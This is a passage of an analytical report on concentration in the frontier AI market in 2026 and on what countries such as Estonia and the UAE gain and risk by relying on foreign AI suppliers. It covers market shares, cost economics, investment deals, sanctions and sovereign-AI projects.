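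Gemini's low share is a little hard to believe. Google announced in August that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites*. Graphite's figures imply that those people each used it about four times a month, while ChatGPT's weekly users averaged about 50 sessions a month. Many people may open Gemini once and not return, or Graphite may have missed some of the ways to reach it on an Android phone.

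Fortune (2026) reported that another tracker, Apptopia, gave ChatGPT only 45.3% of app use in January 2026, with 25.2% for Gemini and 15.2% for Grok. Even with those shares, the index is above 2,900. ChatGPT's share is shrinking in Graphite's count, because its sessions grew by 24% in a year while total sessions for the six chatbots grew by 37%.

Neither Graphite nor Momentic included Meta AI, which had 1.2 billion monthly users by March inside Meta's own apps, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*. Search engines are a bigger omission if they belong in the same market as chatbots, since they have about five times as many monthly visitors. Google handles around 90% of searches, so in that broader market it would be the dominant firm and OpenAI a fast-growing challenger.

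### Business customers

Ramp, an American business payments company, tracks which of its customers pay for AI. In October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. These percentages can't go into the index because many businesses pay more than one supplier. Only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI, so at least half of those that paid must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

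The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* explains that Ramp's index counts how many of its mostly American customers pay a supplier, regardless of how much. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, provide 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two developers therefore depend on a small group of buyers, many of whom have accounts with both.

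### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Market shares also don't show how good the alternatives are. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. In May, Epoch described open-weight models such as DeepSeek as "not too far behind in quality". Customers satisfied with the capabilities of several months ago can get these models from many competing cloud companies or run them on their own machines, while customers who need the newest capabilities have only a few sellers.

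Ramp's data suggest that large spenders still want the newest models. In October, 69.5% of spending went to Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, slightly more than the month before. The average price of usage fell by 21% in a month. OpenRouter's users, by contrast, sent most of their requests to Chinese open-weight models. Open-weight models therefore compete strongly for routine work but much less for the work that earns Anthropic and OpenAI most of their money.

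### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who earns money from frontier models? | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI; HHI probably 2,840 to 4,040 |
| Which chatbot do people use? | Sessions, including phone apps | ChatGPT 81.4%; HHI about 6,720 |
| Whom do American businesses pay? | Ramp's payment data | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%; no HHI possible |
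| Do programmers who can switch use many models? | OpenRouter | Yes; HHI about 1,150 |
| Who controls the chips that developers rent? | Chip ownership, end of 2025 | Five firms own 71%; HHI probably below 1,800 |
| Who has the compute to build frontier models? | Compute used, end of 2025 | Top five developers under half; OpenAI 10% to 15% |
| Where could one supplier halt production? | Shares of chip-making steps | HHI of 8,100 for packaging and about 10,000 for lithography |
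| Which countries do the developers come from? | Models released | China and the United States; HHI about 4,040 in 2025 |

The results differ because a company can be large by one measure and small by another. ChatGPT has twelve times as many sessions as Claude, but OpenAI earns about 60% as much as Anthropic, because most people use ChatGPT for free while Anthropic's business customers pay for what they use. OpenAI's share of compute looks small partly because the world total includes chips used to rank videos and place advertisements. If the total included only the five leading developers, OpenAI's share would be more than a fifth.

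Epoch's compute estimates include research and training, so they cover some of the work on unreleased models. This gives compute one advantage over sales and user numbers as a measure of power.

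## Why does frontier AI tend towards a few firms, and what works against it?

A developer spends billions of dollars on a frontier model before any customer pays for it, so only firms that expect very large sales can afford to try. Economists also describe several ways a leading developer could extend its lead, but the evidence is mixed. In 2026 the two leading developers swapped places, and some customers moved their spending from one to the other within weeks.

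### Fixed costs and scarce inputs

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) separates the cost of training a model from the cost of running it. Pre-training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Running the model is a variable cost, which rises with each question. A developer with more customers can spread the fixed cost over more sales, which economists call an economy of scale. The same model can also edit a letter, check computer code and plan a holiday. The developer can therefore spread the cost over many kinds of work, which is an economy of scope, whereas a firm that built a model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost from them.

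The fixed cost of training a leading model has grown quickly. Google used about $130 million of compute to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, and compute spending on leading models had been roughly tripling each year. Three more years at that pace would bring a single training run to nearly $4 billion, not counting the trial runs that come before it.

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described running costs as relatively low, but by spring 2026 inference consumed more than half of revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Central's *Race to a Trillion*. Economies of scale are weaker when each extra sale adds this much cost, though a developer still needs large sales to pay for training.

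A newcomer with enough money would still struggle to buy the computing power it needs. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely reason is high demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on all its computing in 2025.

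Training data has become harder to collect too. Early developers gathered text from a mostly open web, but by 2024 about 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's crawlers. Google and Meta can still train on what people post to YouTube and Instagram. Newcomers also usually have to pay a premium to hire researchers away from established firms, because researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips and talented colleagues. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages.

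### How many firms can the market hold?

A simple model shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Suppose a market has n equal firms, and each earns

M ÷ (n + 1)²

before it pays its fixed cost, F. M stands for the size of the market. Earnings per firm fall steeply as n rises, because each newcomer takes sales from the others and also pushes down the price. Firms keep entering as long as they can cover F. If M is 900, the results are:

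| Fixed cost (F) | Firms the market supports | What each earns before F | What each would earn if one more entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 36 | 4 | 36 | 25 |
| 144 | 1 | 225 | 100 |

In the last row, the single firm makes a profit of 81 and still attracts no competitor, because two firms would earn only 100 each, too little to cover their fixed costs. High fixed costs can therefore protect a monopoly even when nobody tries to keep rivals out.

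The number of firms depends on the ratio of M to F. If the fixed cost rises from 9 to 36 while the market grows from 900 to 3,600, there is still room for nine firms. Korinek and Vipra could not tell in 2024 whether AI's costs or its market would grow faster. OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest that the two are growing at similar rates. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute, triple the 2025 amount. Revenue is on course to rise from $13 billion to roughly $35 billion, or 2.7 times, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). The comparison is rough because compute spending includes the cost of serving customers, while M is what remains after that cost.

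The model also treats F as given, but developers choose how much to spend. The economist John Sutton studied this choice in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), using food and drink industries in six countries. In a trade like salt, where one seller's product is as good as another's, a larger market has room for more firms. Where firms compete through advertising or research, a larger market gives each firm a reason to spend more, since a better product wins more customers. Smaller firms can't keep up, and the market may hold no more firms than before. In the example, if M grew from 900 to 3,600 but competition pushed F from 36 to 144, there would still be room for only four firms.

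Frontier developers seem to behave much as Sutton's theory predicts. In spring 2026 OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on compute in 2028. Some smaller firms have already dropped out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra think rising investment needs were an important reason for this and similar deals.

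But the largest budget doesn't reliably produce the most successful product. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue the next year. Anthropic expected its training costs to peak at about $30 billion, a quarter of what OpenAI planned to spend but still far more than almost any new company could afford.

### Feedback from users' data

A popular product generates data that can improve it, and the improvement can attract more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market with weaker and stronger versions of this feedback to find when a market with several competing firms ends up with only one. The simulation can't measure how strong the feedback is in practice.

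Korinek and Vipra doubt that feedback from user data is the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that this feedback can favour firms that are behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. The leader may then learn very little from its billionth conversation, while a smaller competitor still learns a lot from its millionth.

ChatGPT has about twelve times as many sessions as Claude, but OpenAI hasn't pulled away, as it should have if conversations were the decisive input. The kind of data may matter more than the amount. A programmer who accepts or rejects a piece of code may provide a more useful training signal than someone asking for a recipe, and Anthropic's coding tool gives it many chances to learn from programmers.

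### Stored context and bundling

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations becomes more useful over time, and a user who leaves loses that history. Companies have more to lose because their engineers have written instructions for one model, tested its answers and connected it to internal files, and would have to repeat some of this work for another. Monthly subscriptions are a smaller obstacle, since trying a second chatbot properly often means paying a second fee.

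Consumers seem to stay with the chatbot they already use. After years of competition, much of it from free products, ChatGPT still has most chatbot sessions, although its share is falling. Habit may explain this just as well as the context ChatGPT stores about its users. Many American businesses already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can move work between the two much more easily.

A firm can also bundle AI with something customers already buy, as Microsoft does with Copilot in its office software. Customers who have already paid for a worse model may then not buy a better one. Microsoft's accounts suggest that bundling has helped less than one might expect. Its AI business took in roughly $34 billion in the year to June 2026, by Bloomberg's estimate, and $24.1 billion of that came from OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI accounted for likely 70% of Microsoft’s AI sales,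 disclosures show*. That leaves about $10 billion for everything else, including Copilot. Anthropic, which has no office suite, earned $17 billion in the following quarter.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer with the best model can use it to write code for the next one and widen its lead. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its owner leaves every competitor behind. The loop only works if AI speeds up research faster than further progress becomes harder. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, and AI makes the researchers 50% faster, the leader still slows down and others may catch up.

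In 2024 Google was producing more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. Even so, no developer has yet gained a lead that the others can't close. By November 2024, 20 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, sixteen laboratories had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4. A strong position in research doesn't always lead to sales either. Business Today reported that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because the model failed to meet safety standards.

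But this record is weak evidence about the future. The loop should strengthen as models do more of the research, and outsiders can't see how far ahead a developer's unreleased models are. The loop could also change the number of competitors faster than any other mechanism here.

### Following Amazon's $50 billion

Suppliers also finance the developers that buy from them. Amazon and OpenAI made one of the largest such agreements in February 2026. The money moves like this:

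1. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It attached a condition to $35 billion of this, that OpenAI first list its shares or achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.
2. OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, as Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, describes.
3. OpenAI pays Amazon for the capacity, and Amazon records the payments as cloud revenue.
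4. Amazon's customers can buy OpenAI's products through its cloud. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of what it earns there, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).
5. If OpenAI prospers, Amazon's stake becomes more valuable.

Circular deals like this are not new. An aircraft maker may lend an airline the money to buy its planes, and the loan is sound as long as passengers eventually pay for tickets. But investors may mistake the supplier's sales for evidence of demand when the supplier provided some of the money.

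*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising. OpenAI's total revenue that quarter was also $10 billion, so investors in effect covered its other costs, from wages to bills from other cloud companies.

These investments favour developers that already have a wealthy backer, since newcomers have to find the cash for their chips elsewhere. But money from Amazon and Google also helped Anthropic become OpenAI's strongest competitor. The effect on competition depends largely on whether a supplier is allowed to back more than one developer. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI made its investors, including Nvidia, agree in October 2024 not to invest in its rivals. Two years later, Nvidia bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares.

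### OpenAI's current terms with Microsoft

Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI while building its own models. The two companies have since loosened the partnership twice. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI (2026) announced the current terms on April 27, 2026.

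| Subject | Before April 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI sells | Microsoft had exclusive hosting rights | Any cloud, but products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
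| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling access to OpenAI's technology | None |
| If OpenAI achieves AGI | Microsoft could lose access to its technology | No effect on access or payments |

Neither company has publicly confirmed the 20% figure. Total revenue-sharing payments are reportedly capped at $38 billion (Outlook Business, *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*). At a 20% rate, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder, although its stake had fallen from about 27% to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

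OpenAI wanted the change because many businesses buy their computing from Amazon or Google. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a leaked memo that the partnership had limited OpenAI's ability to reach these customers, according to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*. In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft got a guaranteed income and no longer risks being cut off if OpenAI declares AGI. Exclusive ties are evidently hard to sustain once a developer is large enough to bargain. But OpenAI is still far from independent, because it has promised to spend so much on Azure.

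### Open-weight models and distillation

Many cloud companies can run the same open-weight model, so the price of using it tends to fall towards the cost of the chips and electricity. A start-up willing to work a little behind the frontier can also adapt the model without paying for pre-training, the largest fixed cost.

Someone still has to pay to train the original model. Meta could give away its early Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, and the first Llama was too far behind the leading models to compete as a paid product. Meta's licence kept out very large competitors by excluding companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

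Distillation makes it cheaper to catch up. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them, which gives the weaker model some of the skill without the developer having to repeat all the research. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well this works by using outputs from its R1 model to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Developers try to stop competitors from distilling their models by banning it in their terms of use and hiding some of the models' reasoning. Someone still has to build the stronger model first, so distillation is more useful for narrowing a lead than for taking it.

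Both practices help customers, but they may leave fewer firms at the frontier. In the free-entry example, a market of 900 with a fixed cost of 36 supports four firms. If free models take enough routine work to shrink the market for paid models to 400, it supports only two. Customers with simple needs would pay much less, but those who need the newest model would have fewer sellers. Spending in 2026 is already divided much like this.

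### Falling prices and easy switching

OpenAI cut the cost of generating text with its GPT-4 models by 92% within 20 months of March 2023. It cut prices in 2026 in response to cheap foreign models as well as Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate*. Foreign models therefore affect OpenAI's prices even when customers don't choose them.

However, a price war may not mean that a market will stay competitive. If two firms sell identical products, each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls until it only just covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought AI pricing was close to it in 2024. At that price neither firm recovers its fixed cost, so in the long run only one can survive. Many digital platforms lost money for years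 in similarly fierce competition. Most of them failed, and the survivors then earned monopoly profits.

Frontier models still differ, which gives their developers some protection from competition. But programmers who use several models can switch suppliers in an afternoon by redirecting their requests. On the website OpenRouter, OpenAI's share of combined business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% after GPT-6's release in September. It fell to the mid-30s after GPT-6.2, according to Freedom Bunker's account of a Wall Street Journal chart. Most of the market probably switches more slowly than OpenRouter's users.

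### Suppliers that serve several developers

Cloud companies have good reason to keep more than one developer in business. At the start of 2026, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that Microsoft's commercial customers had contracted to pay it in future. By then, Microsoft had also announced that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic and that Anthropic would use $30 billion of Azure computing, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. Google sells computing to OpenAI while competing with ChatGPT. A developer that falls out with one supplier can therefore go to another if it can pay.

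The same openness can help the leaders at the expense of weaker competitors. SpaceX could have used Colossus 1 to train Grok but rents it to Anthropic, which has more customers to serve. The deal makes sense for both companies, and it moves computing power from a smaller developer to the largest one by revenue.

### 2026 as a test

In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Within months Anthropic had passed OpenAI. The companies calculate annualised revenue differently, but that alone can't explain a lead as large as Anthropic's.

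| Annualised revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20bn | $9bn |
| Early April 2026 | $24bn | $30bn |
| Summer 2026 | Over $40bn (August) | $65bn (end of July) |
| End of September 2026 | About $50bn | About $68bn (third-quarter revenue times four) |

OpenAI then began to recover. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by nearly half in the third quarter, a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, which had grown by more than 140% the quarter before. But OpenAI's sales stalled after GPT-6.2. Price cuts may explain part of this, since the price of usage fell 21% in October, so the same spending bought about a quarter more of it.

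These reversals are strong evidence against a secure monopoly, because OpenAI lost first place despite having the best-known product, far more users and a larger computing budget. They are much weaker evidence that the market is open to newcomers. The OpenRouter comparison, for example, covers only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would miss any money that went to DeepSeek or Google.

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 ranked among the top three developers' models. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. Two years on, far fewer American businesses pay xAI than pay either of the leaders. A start-up's chances look poor if one of the world's richest people can reach the frontier but not win many business customers.

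The market in 2026 looks like a hard-fought contest between two leaders, with cheap models limiting what they can charge for routine work. Google is the firm most likely to become a third leader, because it owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and can pay for research with money from its other businesses.

Frontier AI could also end up with only one leading firm. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. That would cover about three years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate if OpenAI can spend all of it, but its computing commitments are growing while its sales currently aren't growing. If OpenAI had to cut back sharply, Anthropic would lose its closest competitor and much of its reason to keep prices low.

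## What do countries gain and give up when they rely on a foreign AI company?

A country that buys from a foreign developer gets a technology it could not afford to build. Training a single frontier model may now cost close to $4 billion. Estonia's schools programme, AI Leap, had €4 million for its pilot year, half from the education ministry and half from private partners, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. That paid for a learning app based on ChatGPT, teacher training and research, at about €160 for each of the 25,000 students and teachers. But Estonia depends on a supplier it does not control, and another government can order that supplier to stop serving it.

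### What countries have gained so far

The best-supported gain is time saved for teachers. In a trial in England, science teachers with AI spent 31% less time planning lessons, a saving of about 25 minutes a week, according to the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026). Teachers' own estimates are higher. The 723 Estonian teachers who gave an estimate put their savings at 1.8 hours a week on average, according to Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), and university staff in Slovakia estimated five hours. These surveys cover more tasks than lesson planning, but nobody checked the estimates against a comparison group.

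In *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, Meltzer (2026) reviews recent research and concludes that evidence of students learning more is harder to find. The OECD describes an experiment in Türkiye in which students with GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems, and those with a version designed as a tutor did 127% better. When researchers took the tool away, students who had used the standard version did 17% worse than classmates who had never had it. Those who had used the tutor version largely avoided this loss.

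Estonia's app, called ITI, follows the tutoring approach. It asks students what they are trying to do before it helps them, and its developers test it against 19 criteria written by Estonian educational psychologists. Students told the programme's head, Ivo Visak, that it had potential but was "really annoying", according to ERR News' *AI Leap project lead*. When the interviewer asked ITI for a novelist's pseudonyms, it asked why. Park reports that 182 respondents rated the app 3.07 out of 5 on average. Students may avoid the features that help them learn, and they can easily switch to an ordinary chatbot.

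OpenAI counts more than 20,000 Estonian students, which is close to the number who were offered the app. By March 2026, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those students used the app each week. Researchers expect to finish their analysis of the first year by the end of 2026. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that accounts, usage and satisfaction do not prove learning, and it recommended independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse.

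Most other gains are still promises or counts of participants. OpenAI reports that over a million students in Jordan have used an AI assistant called Siraj, and that officials in Slovakia drafted new professional standards for teachers in hours instead of months. Investment is easier to verify, but results vary by country. Norway is getting a data centre that Microsoft will rent, Britain's is on hold, and Singapore has a pledge of more than S$300 million.

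Countries that host data centres also take on local burdens, because residents share their electricity and water with services that people far away can use. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) cites parts of London where data centres compete with new housing for scarce grid capacity. In Santiago, a court ordered planners to include climate effects in their assessment of a proposed data centre.

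Early access to new models can be valuable too, but a country cannot count on buying it. In April 2026, Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to 12 American technology companies, its closest partners, and about 40 other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, and a minister said the government had already acted on the results. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic but had not tested Mythos, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*. Britain probably benefited from having a public body with the staff to test such a model and a working relationship with its developer.

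### How useful trade becomes a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) why a country's gains from trade can give its partner power over it. A government that can interrupt trade can threaten to take those gains away. The threat is stronger when the other country gains more from the trade and would have more difficulty buying or selling elsewhere.

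Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but only Bulgaria would have suffered badly if it had stopped. Estonia's relationship with OpenAI is similarly lopsided. All the students in its pilot year would make up only about 0.002% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so losing them would barely affect OpenAI.

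Hirschman studied trade between pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is about networks, in which most traffic often passes through a few hubs. One example is SWIFT, the international payment-messaging service. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Both require laws and agencies that can give orders to the company running the hub, so hosting its headquarters is not enough.

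American AI companies fit this description closely. They have customers all over the world, their models run on a few companies' clouds, and US law can compel them to stop a service or hand over data.

### When governments and companies cut off services

On October 9, 2026, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. American companies will have to stop doing business with the court if it does not satisfy American demands within 180 days, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, reported losing his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him in 2025, although Microsoft denied cutting him off. Kimberly Prost, a judge also under US sanctions, lost credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands.

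Companies often do more than the law requires. Another ICC judge, Nicolas Guillou, found that one American company in a chain of suppliers could block a whole service, even in Europe, according to IO+'s *How a French judge exposes your tech dependency* (2026). European banks had good reason to be cautious, because an American fine would cost them far more than losing one customer. Officials may also avoid a case that could put them on a sanctions list, so the threat can work even if no one carries it out.

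Sanctions imposed by governments other than the United States can have the same effect. In July 2025, after the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Sometimes a company withdraws service under its own rules. In July 2024, OpenAI blocked customers in China from connecting their software to its models. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people would approve of that decision, but it shows that a supplier can withdraw a service even from a well-armed state.

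The US order in June 2026 to suspend access to Anthropic's models was a clearer case of a chokepoint in AI. The Commerce Department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to Mythos, but *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept an early version.

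American diplomats say a general "kill switch" for Europe is unrealistic, and some evidence supports them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market and would lose a great deal of money from a shutdown. Washington also issued licences that let companies keep providing the ICC with email and video calls until April 2027. Peter Harrell of Georgetown University reads this as a sign that Washington wants to avoid strengthening the case for European digital independence. A sudden loss of email across an allied country therefore seems unlikely. But Washington has already cut allies off from the newest AI models once, and the Commerce Department can do so again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

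### What the CLOUD Act reaches

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give investigators emails it stored in Ireland. The act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores that data. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider can challenge some orders in court. The act also lets the United States make agreements with other governments about such requests, as it has done with Britain and Australia.

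Storing data locally does not protect it from American law if an American company can still access it. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked a lawyer for Microsoft France whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French public data without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had not happened. Lupa.cz's *Zákaz Mythosu je dalším „proplesknutím“ Evropy* also cites FISA, the American law on foreign intelligence surveillance, whose procedures differ from those of a criminal investigation.

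A customer can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key. That is harder with a chatbot, because the model usually has to process readable text to answer a question. A ministry can reduce the risk by asking the supplier to delete conversations quickly, so that the supplier has fewer to hand over.

### Five meanings of "sovereign"

Suppliers use the word "sovereign" for deals that give countries very different amounts of control. Estonia's contract with OpenAI keeps student data under Estonian control and bars OpenAI from training its wider models on them, according to tportal's *Dok se drugi bave zabranama i ograničenjima AI-ja*. But OpenAI still holds the model. In the UAE, an Emirati company leads the data-centre project, but leading it does not give the company the model weights either.

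| Question | App in Estonian schools | Stargate UAE | Open-weight model on a ministry's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the data lie? | Under Estonian control by contract | In the UAE | In the ministry |
| Who owns the building? | OpenAI's cloud suppliers | A consortium led by G42 | The ministry |
| Who holds the weights? | OpenAI | OpenAI | The ministry has its own copy |
| Whose law applies? | Estonian and EU law, plus US law for OpenAI | Emirati law, plus US law for OpenAI and the chips | Local law, plus US export rules for new chips |
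| Who can switch it off? | Estonia, or OpenAI on its own or on US orders | The building's owners, or OpenAI on its own or on US orders | The ministry |

A government should decide which of these risks it wants to reduce before it pays for a sovereign system. In June, a government with a copy of the weights and machines to run them on could have kept Anthropic's models running, but storing data locally would not have been enough.

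Marciniak defines digital sovereignty as the practical ability to protect data, inspect systems, keep essential services running and change suppliers. By that definition, a country can be sovereign while buying most of its technology abroad. A country that owned its own data centre would still not be sovereign if nobody in its government could check what the system inside was doing.

### A four-part test for Estonia and the UAE

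Marciniak argues that reliance on a company is most dangerous for people's rights when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people they affect have no effective way to get them reviewed. Marciniak developed this four-part test for the EU, but it is useful elsewhere.

ChatGPT is not yet essential to Estonian schools, but it would become so if they built their lessons and assessments around it. OpenAI is also partly replaceable, because teachers have premium accounts for both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and the 19 criteria could guide an app built on another model. But OpenAI and Google are both American, so having both accounts doesn't protect schools against an order from the US government.

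Estonia has made its side of the project fairly open. AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics and published its findings. The 12 risks include a price rise that strains the state budget, a service failure, and a foreign provider's model conveying values that conflict with Estonia's. OpenAI's decisions about training and updates are harder for outsiders to see. Estonian parents and teachers can use national and EU law to seek review of a school's or ministry's decisions, but they have no practical way to challenge an American export order. Estonia does not yet meet all four conditions, though it would come much closer to meeting the first if the app became part of everyday schooling.

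The UAE data centre still did not have its first 200 megawatts in late October, so it was not yet an important service. It could become one if the state oil company and government offices come to rely on it. The full terms of the project are secret. The Emirati government could replace OpenAI more easily than the chips, because Microsoft and xAI also have projects in the country but the chips need American approval. American courts offer little help with export decisions, so the Emirati government has to negotiate. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati diplomat, told Axios that trusted partners should help design export controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

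The Emirati government can bargain with OpenAI because it invests in the company and supplies land and electricity, but UAE residents have much less leverage. If an AI system contributed to a decision against them, they would have to complain to the same state that bought it, and they would learn little from the state's contracts. They are closer to meeting all four of Marciniak's conditions than Estonian students are, even though their government has more influence over its supplier than Estonia's does.

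### What the alternatives cost and have produced

A government can already run an open-weight model on its own machines, though a server powerful enough for a large model costs several hundred thousand dollars and needs staff to maintain it. The Czech-founded company Aisle searches for software flaws with open models that can run on isolated machines in Europe. Its co-founder Stanislav Fořt said after the June order that Aisle often beats Mythos at finding previously unknown flaws. Aisle sells this service, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its approach shows how specialised software can improve the results of a cheaper model.

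Public projects aim for more control over how a model is made. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model Apertus, with its weights, training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. It performed roughly as well as Meta's models from 2024, far behind the most capable models. But outside researchers can examine it much more thoroughly than ChatGPT.

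The EU is mainly paying for computing power. Its AI factories give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers, and its planned gigafactories would each have about 100,000 advanced chips. India rents processors to its developers at a subsidised price and chose several developers, including the start-up Sarvam, to build models for Indian languages.

| Project | Budget | Results |
|---|---|---|
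| Apertus, Switzerland | CHF 20 million for the wider research initiative, plus supercomputer time | Two open models, released in September 2025 |
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for factories and supercomputers, 2021–2027 | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion planned for up to five sites | 76 expressions of interest by June 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years | About 38,000 processors by late 2025; Sarvam presented two large models in February 2026 |
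| OpenEuroLLM, 20 European organisations | €37.4 million | Began in February 2025; building open models for European languages |
| Latam-GPT, led by Chile | About $550,000 | First version presented in February 2026 |

Joint projects let smaller countries share costs and collect text in languages that commercial developers may neglect, but these countries may still depend on foreign companies. The Latam-GPT team trained its first version on Amazon's cloud, and most of the other projects use Nvidia chips. Governments are also joining American arrangements while they build their own. In June, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere described their approach as working with the American system where they can and "We'll build around what we can't".

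### Would a usable fallback be enough?

The usual objection to these projects is that they cost a lot and lag behind. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, 40 times India's five-year AI budget. Even if each of India's 38,000 processors matched an H100, together they would provide about 2% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A country that made its hospitals and schools use a weaker national model would give up benefits every day to protect itself from an event that might never happen.

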